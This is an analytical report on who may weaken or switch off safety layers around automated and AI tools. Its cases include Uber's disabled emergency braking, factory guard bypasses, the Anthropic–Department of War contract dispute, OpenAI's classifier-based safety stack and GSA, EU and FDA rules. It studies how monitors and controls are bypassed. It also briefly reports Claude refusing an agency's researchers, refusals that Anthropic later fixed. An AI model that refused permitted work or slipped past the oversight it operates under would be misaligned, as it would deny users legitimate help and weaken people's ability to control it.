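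The alert was an ordinary rule, not an AI model, and it didn't block anything. Still, nearly every mechanism that protects a rule from local administrators would have protected this one. Vendor hosting would have kept it in place, a signature check would have passed because the company had approved it, and remote attestation would have shown that the correct software was running. A clinic that tried to remove the alert would have appeared to be tampering with the system.

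Only someone who didn't depend on the vendor's income could have prevented the arrangement, such as a clinical committee that had to approve each new alert before it went live. A published record of each rule, its evidence, and who had paid for it or helped write it would have exposed the arrangement if the entries were honest, but the vendor had a strong reason to leave out the payment. Criminal law eventually worked, but only after three years of alerts.

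The case disproves the claim that vendor control is enough by itself. It doesn't show how common such deals are, and the number of alerts is a poor guide to how many patients received an opioid they would not otherwise have had.

### Uber: an emergency brake that got in the way

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo XC90, had Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which was independent of Uber's software and so came close to being an override layer. Uber had set Volvo's system to switch off whenever Uber's computer was driving.

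The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report explained why Volvo's automatic braking was switched off when Uber's self-driving system was in control. Uber's radar and Volvo's used the same frequencies, so each might misread the other's signals. Volvo's brake unit also had no way to prioritize one command if both systems tried to brake. These were real engineering problems, and conflicting brake commands could themselves have caused a crash.

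Uber's replacement was weaker. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded her earlier movements when predicting her path. When it detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent false alarms from making the car brake hard unnecessarily. The human operator, who was the last safeguard, had been looking at her phone.

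Adding a delay is a common way to reduce false blocks. A hospital can reasonably make the low-pressure rule wait for 15 minutes of low readings, because a doctor still has most of the available time to act. The car's one-second delay used nearly all the time it had left.

An interlock could have prevented the change by blocking Uber's computer from driving unless an independent emergency brake was working. Volvo or a regulator would have had to control the interlock, because Uber's engineers had full access to the car. A log would have added little, since the people who disabled the brake knew they had done so and believed it was necessary. An outside reviewer who read the configuration before testing began might have asked what would stop the car if both the software and the operator failed.

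Volvo later simulated the crash for the investigators with its emergency braking switched on. In 17 of 20 variations the car avoided Herzberg, and in the other three it hit her at under 10 miles an hour. This is strong evidence that the disabled safeguard mattered, although it comes from the company that made the system. The Safety Board nevertheless named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor management of safety risks among the contributing factors. After the crash, Uber changed its radar and kept Volvo's emergency braking on while its own computer drove, so the conflict between the two systems was solvable. It isn't possible to tell from one accident how many other disabled braking systems never led to a death.

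### How common it is: guards on factory machines

The best-known figures on how often people disable safeguards come from factories. Metalworking machines have guards, such as a door that cuts the power when someone opens it. A survey published in 2006 by the HVBG, then the umbrella body of Germany's industrial accident insurers, estimated that 37% of the protective devices on these machines were disabled, either permanently or some of the time.

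People bypassed guards mostly for practical reasons, such as working faster, seeing the workpiece better, or setting up the machine and clearing faults without stopping it each time. Some machines had no proper mode for jobs that had to be done with the door open, so workers could only do them by bypassing the door switch. Workers who did this weren't necessarily careless, and supervisors often knew.

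A guard switch that accepts only its own coded key is harder to bypass with tape or a spare magnet. It works like a signature check, and it fails in the same way if the factory owner buys a second key. Inspections would reveal a defeated guard but not prevent someone from defeating it. Giving the machine a slow, safe mode for setting up removes the reason to defeat the guard. For the triage tool, the equivalent would be a quick, legitimate way to handle patients for whom the low-pressure rule is wrong, such as a second doctor who answers within minutes.

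The 37% can't serve as an estimate for AI tools because it comes from respondents' reports rather than a count of machines, and it describes one industry twenty years ago. The figure is all the more worrying because the machine workers defeated guards that protected their own hands, while an administrator who lowers a blood pressure limit puts only the patients at risk.

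## Contract evidence: how vendors and governments divide control

A contract can forbid a deployer from weakening a safety layer even where nothing technical prevents it, and it can also require the vendor to remove a safeguard. Since 2025 the US government has argued with AI companies over both kinds of term in purchases of language models for military and office work. These deals don't involve triage tools, but a public hospital buying one would have to settle the same points.

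### Seven clauses and who would notice a breach

If such a hospital bought the triage tool with the low-pressure rule, seven kinds of contract clause would affect the rule. The clauses' wording here is invented.

| Clause | Wording for the triage tool | If someone breaks it | Who would find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No modification | The hospital may not change or disable the rule outside the agreed procedure | The vendor can sue or end the contract | The vendor, if it hosts the rule or receives attestation reports; otherwise perhaps nobody |
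| Permitted uses | The hospital may use the tool only for adults in the emergency department | The vendor can sue or end the contract | Hospital staff; the vendor only if it sees the cases |
| Audit rights | An outside reviewer may inspect the log and submit fictitious patients | The reviewer reports the refusal | The reviewer, immediately |
| Notice of changes | Each side tells the other within seven days if it loosens a rule | The other side can claim its losses, if it can prove any | Anyone who compares rule files |
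| Suspension | Either side may stop the tool if the rule fails | A court can order the tool stopped | Both sides, immediately |
| Liability | Whoever loosened the rule pays for the harm | A court decides who pays | The patient's lawyer, if the log survives |
| Exit | The vendor supports the tool for six more months and the hospital keeps the log | The hospital loses the tool, the evidence or both | The hospital, when it tries to leave |

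The no-modification clause matters most for the layer, but the vendor would struggle to enforce it. Courts normally award a party its own loss, and the vendor loses nothing if the hospital lowers the limit from 65 to 55, because the hospital still pays its fee. The patient is harmed, but she didn't sign the contract and usually can't sue under it. The vendor could end the contract, but it would lose a customer, and the hospital's other patients would lose whatever protection the tool still gave them. The two sides could agree on a fixed payment for each breach, though courts may refuse to enforce a sum far above any plausible loss.

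Audit rights are easier to enforce because a hospital that turns the reviewer away gives the vendor reason to suspect a problem. They also make the other clauses more useful, since without them a vendor that doesn't host the tool would have to rely on the hospital to report its own breach.

### Two limits that Anthropic could not enforce

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024. The main source for the facts of their dispute with the company is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

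The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security work, has only a monitor that scores prompts for risk. The monitor can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see its scores. Once the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) or its contractor has a copy of the model, Anthropic can't read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down.

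Anthropic's usage policy for the Department prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called this policy "a purely contractual limit", and no mechanism like an override layer enforced it. If an analyst had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from a leak, if at all.

In autumn 2025 the Department of War told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing surveillance law was not written with AI's capabilities in mind. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

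The two sides also disagreed about exceptions. Under Secretary Emil Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the Department would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross either limit. This would have been break-glass access with the vendor as approver. In the warfarin trial, even a call to the hospital's own pharmacy didn't prevent delays, so a commander mid-operation would have good reason to object to calling a vendor. But the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

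On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that bars a supplier from sensitive systems. He also suggested he might use an emergency production law to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation.

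Both sides fought hard over the limit even though Anthropic couldn't enforce it. A written prohibition would still have mattered, because the Department's own lawyers would have had to take it into account and an employee who reported a breach could have pointed to it.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, reached its own agreement with the Department on the same day. It published part of the wording the next day and added to it on 2 March. In OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company names three limits, but the published contract terms are narrower than its summary of them:

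| Limit as OpenAI states it | What the published wording prohibits |
|---|---|
| No directing of autonomous weapons | Independently directing them wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" |
| No mass domestic surveillance | Intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | Decisions that the same laws and policies reserve for a person |

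Apart from these limits, the Department may use the system "for all lawful purposes", much the same phrase that Anthropic rejected. Two of the three limits depend partly on the Department's own policy. If the Department stopped requiring human control of a certain weapon, and no law or regulation required it, the weapons term would no longer cover that weapon.

OpenAI says the contract refers to today's laws and policies, so later changes can't loosen the limits. The published wording only partly supports this. It gives a date for the Department's directive on testing autonomous weapons, but the sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" with no date. It also names a surveillance law by its year, but that doesn't clearly exclude later amendments. Another term in the contract may settle this, but OpenAI has published only what it calls the relevant language.

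The surveillance term is stronger than the other two. The March addition covers deliberate tracking, including tracking that uses personal data the Department buys from companies. This closes one of the gaps in existing law that worried Anthropic. But the word "intentionally" leaves unclear whether the term covers an analyst who searches a large foreign data set and collects thousands of Americans' messages in the process.

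OpenAI relies more on technical control than on contract wording. It says it runs the "safety stack", including classifiers that check how people use the models, and keeps full discretion over it. It also says the models run only in the cloud, not on weapons or other equipment in the field, and that OpenAI staff with security clearances work with the Department. If this description is accurate, a local administrator in the Department can't switch the checks off. But the published contract wording includes none of these three arrangements, so an outsider can't tell whether the Department could demand a change or whether OpenAI would have to disclose one. Full discretion also allows OpenAI to weaken the checks, and a vendor may use such freedom to serve a paying customer or sponsor, as Practice Fusion did.

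The classifiers also have access to only part of what happens. They can process a request to summarise 10,000 messages, but may not detect where the messages came from or what the analyst will do with the summary. Hossain and colleagues had the same difficulty with agent plans.

OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Department breaks the terms. OpenAI's own classifiers or staff would be most likely to detect a breach. But staff who learned of it through classified work couldn't lawfully tell the public, and OpenAI would be ending a contract with a customer that had just tried to exclude another supplier from defence work.

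Amodei dismissed the reported safety layer as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later reached the press. He was a competitor who had lost his contract hours earlier, so the memo is poor evidence of how well the layer works. His argument about outdated surveillance law is a better criticism, because a limit tied to existing law has the same gaps as that law.

OpenAI criticised other companies for relying mainly on usage policies, and the court's account of Claude Gov supports that criticism. OpenAI's arrangement is probably better at catching an individual analyst who misuses the model, but Anthropic's wording protected better against a policy change by the Department's leadership, provided that someone there reported the breach.

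### The designation in two courts

Hegseth based the formal designation of 3 March on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. One statute, section 3252 of the military code, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), refers to "any person" rather than an "adversary".

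According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, Judge Rita Lin in California issued an early ruling for Anthropic on 26 March, but the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., declined in April to suspend the FASCSA designation during the case. The appeals judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war.

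On 27 August the California court ruled mostly for Anthropic in its final judgment. The government first claimed that the company might disable or alter Claude during an operation. It later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque, and argued that it could no longer trust Anthropic. The court held that officials had unlawfully punished the company for criticising them. The officials' conduct also did not suggest that they feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract.

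The Washington court reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic might have no access to its models after delivery, but held that the way Anthropic trained Claude could still restrict the Department's operations. The majority read FASCSA as not requiring hostile intent. It also found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements.

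Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two incidents that persuaded the majority. Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a possible military operation would break its terms. The California court took a milder view of what appear to be the same events. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had used the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the refusals. In the military case, an executive had asked a contractor a question, and Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) criticises the majority for relying on refusals that Anthropic had since resolved.

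Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Steptoe reports that she read FASCSA as requiring malicious intent, like the other statute.

The ruling could matter well beyond Anthropic, because an override layer is designed to restrict what a customer can do. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that agencies could now use the statute against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with the government's aims. A vendor that refused to unlock a safety rule might then lose the business of both the agency and its contractors. It isn't clear how far the ruling reaches, because a court might defer less to a public hospital than to a defence department in wartime.

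The Department doesn't seem to have been mainly concerned about a vendor's power to interrupt a service. OpenAI runs its models on cloud servers and updates the classifiers itself, so it could probably interrupt its service during an operation far more easily than Anthropic could. The Department accepted this arrangement from OpenAI, which also agreed to "all lawful purposes". OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not receive the designation.

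On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the petition on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the petition was still pending, and Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably grant it, because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. So far Anthropic has won under one statute and lost under the other, and the Department can still exclude it.

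### Three versions of a federal AI clause

While the Department argued with Anthropic, the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, was drafting a standard clause for AI contracts. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and prohibited an AI system from refusing a task because of the vendor's "discretionary policies".

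The prohibition would have caused problems for an override layer. GSA added that vendors did not have to retrain a model or alter its weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. A refusal learned in training could therefore arguably stay, but the vendor would have to remove a filter or rule outside the model if it enforced the vendor's own policy. Suppose a veterans' hospital bought the triage tool and wanted it to return "discharge" for the woman with a mean pressure of 60. The hospital could have argued that the vendor's low-pressure rule was a discretionary policy.

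The vendor's best answer would have been to make the rule the hospital's own requirement. Under the draft, the two sides could revise the licence terms, including the ban on refusals, in an individual order, so a limit of 65 written into the order would no longer be imposed by the vendor.

GSA published a revised draft on 17 June. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, welcomed its narrower licence. The ban on refusals appears to have gone at this stage, and published summaries of the final text don't mention one. GSA issued that text on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. The three versions differ on several points that affect a safety layer:

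| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | AI capabilities in general | Language models that process government data | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Refusals based on vendor policy | Prohibited | Prohibition apparently dropped | No prohibition in published summaries |
| Government's right to suspend use | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | The same | At any time |
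| Vendor's share of removal costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, for breaching rules on unbiased AI | Capped | At most 25% of the affected order |
| Conflict with the vendor's own terms | The GSA clause prevails | The GSA clause prevails | The GSA clause prevails |

The June cap comes from Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Mondaq (2026) compares the scope and precedence of the last two versions. The suspension right and the 25% cap come from Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026).

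The clause in the last row of the table limits what a vendor can protect through its standard terms, because the clause overrides any usage policy that conflicts with it. A vendor that wants to forbid changes to a safety rule should therefore negotiate that prohibition into the order rather than rely on click-through terms.

MeriTalk reports that the final clause requires "commercially reasonable means" for the government to oversee the system, intervene and trace its actions. The clause gives an agency the tools to overrule a model but doesn't oblige it to use them. If the triage tool shows a doctor an "escalate" button, the vendor may have met this requirement even if no doctor ever presses it.

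The vendor must also supply an audit trail that summarises the steps the system records when it reasons, looks things up or acts in several stages. The March draft called for more detail, including links to every source and the reason for choosing one model over another. Neither version requires a hash chain or outside witnesses, so an agency that controls the trail could edit it.

A vendor must tell the government within seven days of a material change that weakens safety guardrails. This notice would help if the vendor quietly lowered the limit in the triage tool, but an emergency department that sees 300 patients a day could treat 2,100 people before the notice arrived. The vendor must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours of learning about it. If it doesn't, the agency would have to discover the problem through its own tests.

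The final clause lets the government run automated tests for safety, bias and other qualities. In March, GSA specified that the tests covered the system as set up for government users, which would include a rule layer around the model. But the final text, as quoted by Will, refers to tests of "the LLM" (the language model). An agency should ask for the whole tool to be tested, because a model can pass while the rule layer around it is switched off.

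Other terms in the March draft would have limited what a vendor could observe. Its staff could have viewed government data only when strictly necessary to run the system or respond to an incident. When the contract ended, the vendor would have had to delete all government data, which GSA defined to include logs. This would have protected privacy, but it would also have destroyed the vendor's copy of the audit log, which the agency couldn't edit. According to Mondaq, the final definition of the system's outputs no longer includes logs, so vendors may be able to keep some of them.

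GSA's clause mainly protects the government from its vendors. Its seven-day notice requirement applies when a vendor weakens a safeguard, but not when the agency does. The notice requirement wouldn't have exposed the removal of the "release" recommendation from ICE's detention tool, because ICE made that change itself and the tool contained no language model.

### Who should have the last word

Vendors' best argument is that they know where their products fail. Anthropic told the Department that its limits reflected Claude's behaviour in testing, including unusual cases and known faults. Others can check such a claim, because the Department and its cloud providers already test each Claude model before use. They could publish or share results showing whether it is reliable enough for a given task.

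Preventing misuse is a weaker basis for vendor control, because it requires the vendor to judge its customer's aims. Anthropic may be right that surveillance law is out of date, but its managers are unelected, and another company could use the same power to protect a political ally. OpenAI says in its July principles that companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It also supports legislation on the riskiest military uses.

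The government's case rests on democratic accountability. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) argued in a brief to the Washington court that officials who answer to the president and the public must decide how to conduct a war. It added that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche similarly said in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* that operational control belongs to the president and the Department.

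This argument is convincing when a vendor can stop a system that people depend on. In March the Department gave its own offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, so it evidently couldn't replace them overnight. A vendor with an off switch could have had a veto during that time. The argument is much less convincing against a written limit that the vendor can't enforce. Hegseth said that the Department had many other suppliers, and the California court noted that the Department was free to choose among them.

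Accountability also requires that the public can find out what officials have done. ICE answered to elected presidents the whole time it kept its scoring rules secret. An agency has a better claim to the final say over a safety rule if it publishes the rule and every change to it.

Neither side in the Anthropic case represented the people who use the tools. A doctor can notice things that a rule doesn't account for, and reviewers in Riyadh judged that most of the bypasses they examined were appropriate. That is a good reason to let staff set a rule aside for one patient, but not to let them rewrite it for everyone. ICE made the mistake of changing the rule for everyone when it retuned its tool to satisfy its officers.

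A contract for the triage tool could give each party the decision it is best placed to make. The vendor would list the uses its tests support. The hospital and a health authority would set the pressure limit and write it into the order, and a doctor could bypass the rule for one patient by recording a reason. Lowering the limit would require the health authority's signature, and the vendor would have to refuse an unsigned change. Neither OpenAI's published wording nor GSA's March draft gives anyone outside the two contracting parties a say in such a change.

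## Laws and standards on changing a safety layer

A contract binds only the hospital and the vendor, who may both prefer a weaker rule. A law can bind them whether or not they agree, and a regulator can enforce it on behalf of patients, who are not party to the contract. The strength of the law's protection for the low-pressure rule depends on who is held responsible if the hospital weakens the rule, and on whether outsiders would find out.

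### When a lower limit makes the hospital a provider

The EU's AI Act puts most duties on the "provider", which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and fewer on the deployer. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act's text as it has stood since July 2026. The list of high-risk uses includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", so the triage tool falls under the Act's strictest rules short of a ban.

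Having a doctor in the loop doesn't change this, according to the European Commission's draft guidelines, which Mondaq's *EU AI Act* summarises. The guidelines also treat AI systems that jointly influence a decision as one system, so that companies can't escape the rules by splitting a product. The low-pressure rule isn't AI, but a vendor that sells it as part of the tool would struggle to argue that the Act doesn't cover it.

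A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. This means a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its conformity assessment, the check that the product meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect compliance with those requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. Suppose the vendor's assessment covered pressure limits from 60 to 70:

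| What happens at the hospital | Substantial modification? | Who is answerable |
|---|---|---|
| The pharmacist lowers the limit from 65 to 62 | No, the vendor planned for it | The vendor for the range, the hospital for following the instructions |
| An administrator lowers it to 55 | Probably | The hospital, as the new provider |
| An administrator switches the rule off for a ward | Probably | The hospital, as the new provider |
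| IT staff average the readings over several hours before the rule receives them | Unclear | The hospital, at least for the quality of the data |
| A doctor bypasses the rule for one patient | No | The hospital, for its supervision of staff |

As the new provider, the hospital would have to assess, document and register the altered tool and run a quality management system. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the vendor is no longer the provider of that tool, but it must share its documentation, describe known failures and give the hospital access for testing. These are heavy consequences for changing one number on a settings page. They might deter a hospital that has taken legal advice, but an administrator whose hospital is full may not know about them.

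The definition also gives vendors a reason to include loose settings in their assessments. If a vendor's assessment covers every limit from 40 to 70, a hospital that chooses 55 has made a planned change and doesn't become the provider. The vendor would remain responsible for the tool at 55 and would have to justify the range, but for most of the listed uses, providers do the assessment themselves. An outside body would review the range only if another law required it, as EU medical device law often does.

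Nobody can yet be sure how large a change must be to count as substantial. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) says that customers generally can't substantially modify an off-the-shelf tool with a specific function. That may be true of a sealed product, but it fits poorly with a tool whose settings page can disable a safety rule. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, noted in June that the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the question.

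### Insiders, supervisors and logs

Article 15, the Act's main article on tampering, requires high-risk systems to resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. This covers a hacker who lowers the limit but not a local administrator, who is the person most likely to weaken the layer. The administrator works for the deployer, has permission to open the settings page and can change the limit without exploiting a vulnerability.

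The article on risk management comes closer to requiring a lock. A provider must evaluate the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. A vendor whose customers keep complaining about escalations can foresee that one of them will set the limit too low, so a regulator could argue that the software should refuse a limit of 55. That argument could fail, because another clause ties protective measures to the risks of using the system as intended.

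Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people who supervise the tool be able to disregard or reverse its output in any particular situation. A hard stop on discharging the woman with low blood pressure can still comply, because the Act requires these powers only "as appropriate and proportionate", and a stop that a second doctor can lift leaves the decision with people. The article concerns single cases, so it gives an administrator no right to lower the limit for everyone.

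Under Article 12, the tool must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, including events that help identify a risk or a substantial modification. A tool that let someone change the limit without leaving a record would probably break this rule. But the Act lists the minimum contents of a log only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. It doesn't require a hash chain or an outside copy to expose later edits to the log.

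Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The period should suit the tool's purpose, but a hospital that kept logs only for the minimum period could delete the woman's entry before her family found a lawyer. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that most medium-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that these cover a specific AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

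The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to use the system according to the provider's instructions, which may be the most useful duty for the low-pressure rule. If the manual forbids limits below 60, a hospital that sets 55 breaks the law whether or not the change is a substantial modification. The vendor can therefore create or remove this legal limit by adding or omitting one sentence in the manual.

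The hospital doesn't have to tell anyone that it has changed the number. It must tell patients that it uses a high-risk AI system, but it doesn't have to tell them which rules it has loosened. If the tool directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, the hospital must immediately tell the vendor and then the authorities. Staff can report a death at home only if they connect it with a setting that someone changed months earlier.

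Public hospitals must also send the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, an assessment of the tool's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment covers how people supervise the tool and what the hospital will do if something goes wrong, and the hospital must update it when its contents change. The Act doesn't explicitly require the assessment to include the tool's safety limits, but an authority that insisted on including them could notice if they changed.

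### Postponed to 2027, 2028 or later

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that, six days before that date, an amendment postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include triage. The law firm Garrigues gives 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. A triage tool could belong to both groups, so a careful hospital would prepare for the earlier date.

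Tools already in use may be exempt for longer. According to Osborne Clarke's text, the Act will cover a high-risk system supplied before the start date only if its design later changes significantly. A private hospital that starts using the triage tool in November 2027 could lower the limit to 55 the following year and argue that changing one number isn't a significant design change. If that argument succeeded, neither the logging duty nor the duty to follow instructions would apply. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

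Once the duties apply, a provider or deployer that breaches them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. Each EU country decides how far its authorities may fine public bodies, so a public hospital may face a much smaller fine than a private one, or none.

### Machinery and the nearest thing to a locked rule

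The EU's Machinery Regulation has stricter wording than the AI Act on changing a safety rule. It starts to apply on 20 January 2027, according to Van der Zwaan (2026), of the software company Solid Sands. The regulation covers machines with moving parts and their safety software, so it would apply to a factory robot but not to the triage tool.

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, 2023) requires manufacturers to set the limits of each safety function in their risk assessment. The control system must prevent the machine or its operators from changing settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard. EU machinery law counts people who adjust, maintain or repair a machine as operators, so a maintenance technician should not be able to raise a robot's speed limit near people to a dangerous level. If the same wording applied to the triage tool,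 its software would have to refuse a limit of 55, and a warning in the manual would not be enough.

The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software or configuration, whether legitimate or not, and be able to show at any time which safety software it is running. A log of interventions and uploaded versions of the safety software must be available for five years after each upload. If a safety system learns, data about its safety decisions must be available for one year.

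Five years is ten times the AI Act's minimum and would probably outlast most disputes. However, the logs serve only to show a national authority, on reasoned request, that the machine complies. This provision gives an injured worker no right to see them. The owner may also keep the logs on its own premises.

The regulation permits a special mode for work that requires a guard to be open or disabled. Selecting this mode must switch off all other modes and allow dangerous movements only under reduced risk and while someone holds down a control. Such a mode removes one of the main reasons German metalworkers gave for defeating guards.

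An owner can still replace the whole control unit. Someone who substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties, as under the AI Act, but the definition of substantial modification is narrower. The change must create a new hazard or increase a risk, and must also require new guards or measures to keep the machine stable or strong. An owner who raises a speed limit might argue that no new guard is needed. Workplace safety law would then have to cover the danger.

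Manufacturers also have little settled guidance on how to protect the software. The European standard on protecting machines against corruption, prEN 50742, was still a draft in 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* (2026).

### American rules for clinical software

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates clinical software only if it counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts decision software that meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information such as patient records, and must give its recommendations to health professionals. Those professionals must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

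FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. The agency still says that a clinician facing an urgent decision may not have time for such a review, so an emergency triage tool would probably count as a device. The revised guidance is more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate. A tool that advised family doctors on routine blood pressure treatment might now fall outside FDA's device rules, and FDA would then have no control over who could change the tool's limits.

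For AI devices, FDA can approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. In guidance it reissued in August 2025, FDA asks the manufacturer to describe each planned change, provide a protocol for testing and introducing it, and assess its risks and benefits. A plan for the triage tool might allow limits between 60 and 70 if the manufacturer first tested each new limit on the hospital's stored cases. Different hospitals could then have different limits. A change outside the plan may need a new application if it could significantly affect safety.

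This procedure is a better check on the allowed range than the AI Act's self-assessment, because FDA reviews the plan before any hospital uses it. But the plan binds the manufacturer, so if the manufacturer leaves the setting open and a hospital chooses 55, it is much less clear that the hospital has broken a rule. FDA regulations treat anyone who significantly changes a finished device's safety specifications as a "remanufacturer" with many of a manufacturer's duties. A hospital that rewrote the tool's safety rule might qualify, but FDA doesn't appear to have used this definition against a hospital for loosening an AI tool's safety limit.

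People outside the hospital would most likely learn of the change through an injury. If a device may have caused a death, the hospital must report it to FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days, and it must report serious injuries to the manufacturer. As in Europe, the hospital will report only if someone suspects the tool.

### Police reports in California and Utah

California's Senate Bill 524, in force since January 2026, responds to the lack of saved drafts in tools such as Draft One. When police use AI to write a report, the department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report. The report must also disclose that AI was used and name the program, and the officer must sign to confirm that the facts are correct.

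The department must also keep an audit trail for the same period, identifying at least the person who used the AI and any video or audio footage used to write the report. A defence lawyer who obtains the draft can check whether the model or the officer introduced a disputed claim, and then compare that claim with the footage.

The trail doesn't have to show the model's version or which of the tool's optional safeguards were on, so a department could switch off the check that inserts deliberate errors into drafts and still comply. The department also keeps the draft, and the law doesn't require protection against later editing. The law sets no specific penalty, so a missing draft may matter mostly in court, where it could damage the prosecution's case.

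Utah's Senate Bill 180, which took effect in May 2025, is much weaker. Police departments must have a policy on generative AI, reports written with it must carry a notice saying so, and the officer must certify that they have checked the text. Utah doesn't require departments to keep the AI's draft or an audit trail, so a reader can't tell which sentences the AI wrote.

### How chemical plants switch off a safety function

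Refineries and chemical plants have managed this problem for decades. A control system might keep a reactor at 80°C, while a separate safety system cuts the heat if the reactor reaches 120°C. IEC 61511, the international standard for these safety systems, requires them to be separate enough that a fault or change in the control system can't undermine the protection. Designers usually achieve this with separate sensors, controllers and valves.

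The triage tool does not meet this ideal. Its rule is separate from the model, but both take the blood pressure from the same patient record, so one wrong entry can cause errors in both. A stricter design would send the rule a reading directly from the monitor.

In a process plant, a "bypass" means switching a safety function off for a period, for instance to test a sensor. This is closer to suspending the low-pressure rule for a whole department than to passing it for one patient. IEC 61511 sets conditions for running the plant during a bypass:

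1. Engineers analyse the danger and decide what other measures will replace the missing protection.
2. An authorised person approves the bypass.
3. The plant sets a maximum time for it.
4. Operators can see that the function is off.
5. Staff record the bypass in a log.

If a faulty monitor forced the hospital to suspend the low-pressure rule, nurses could measure blood pressure by hand and a senior doctor could check every discharge. These replacement measures are the most valuable part of the procedure, because the AI laws and commercial approval systems don't require anything similar when someone turns off a rule.

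A permanent change to the shutdown temperature counts as a modification. The plant has to analyse its effects, authorise it before work starts, and test and document the result. Someone senior who wasn't involved in the work must take part in the safety assessment, but can work for the same employer.

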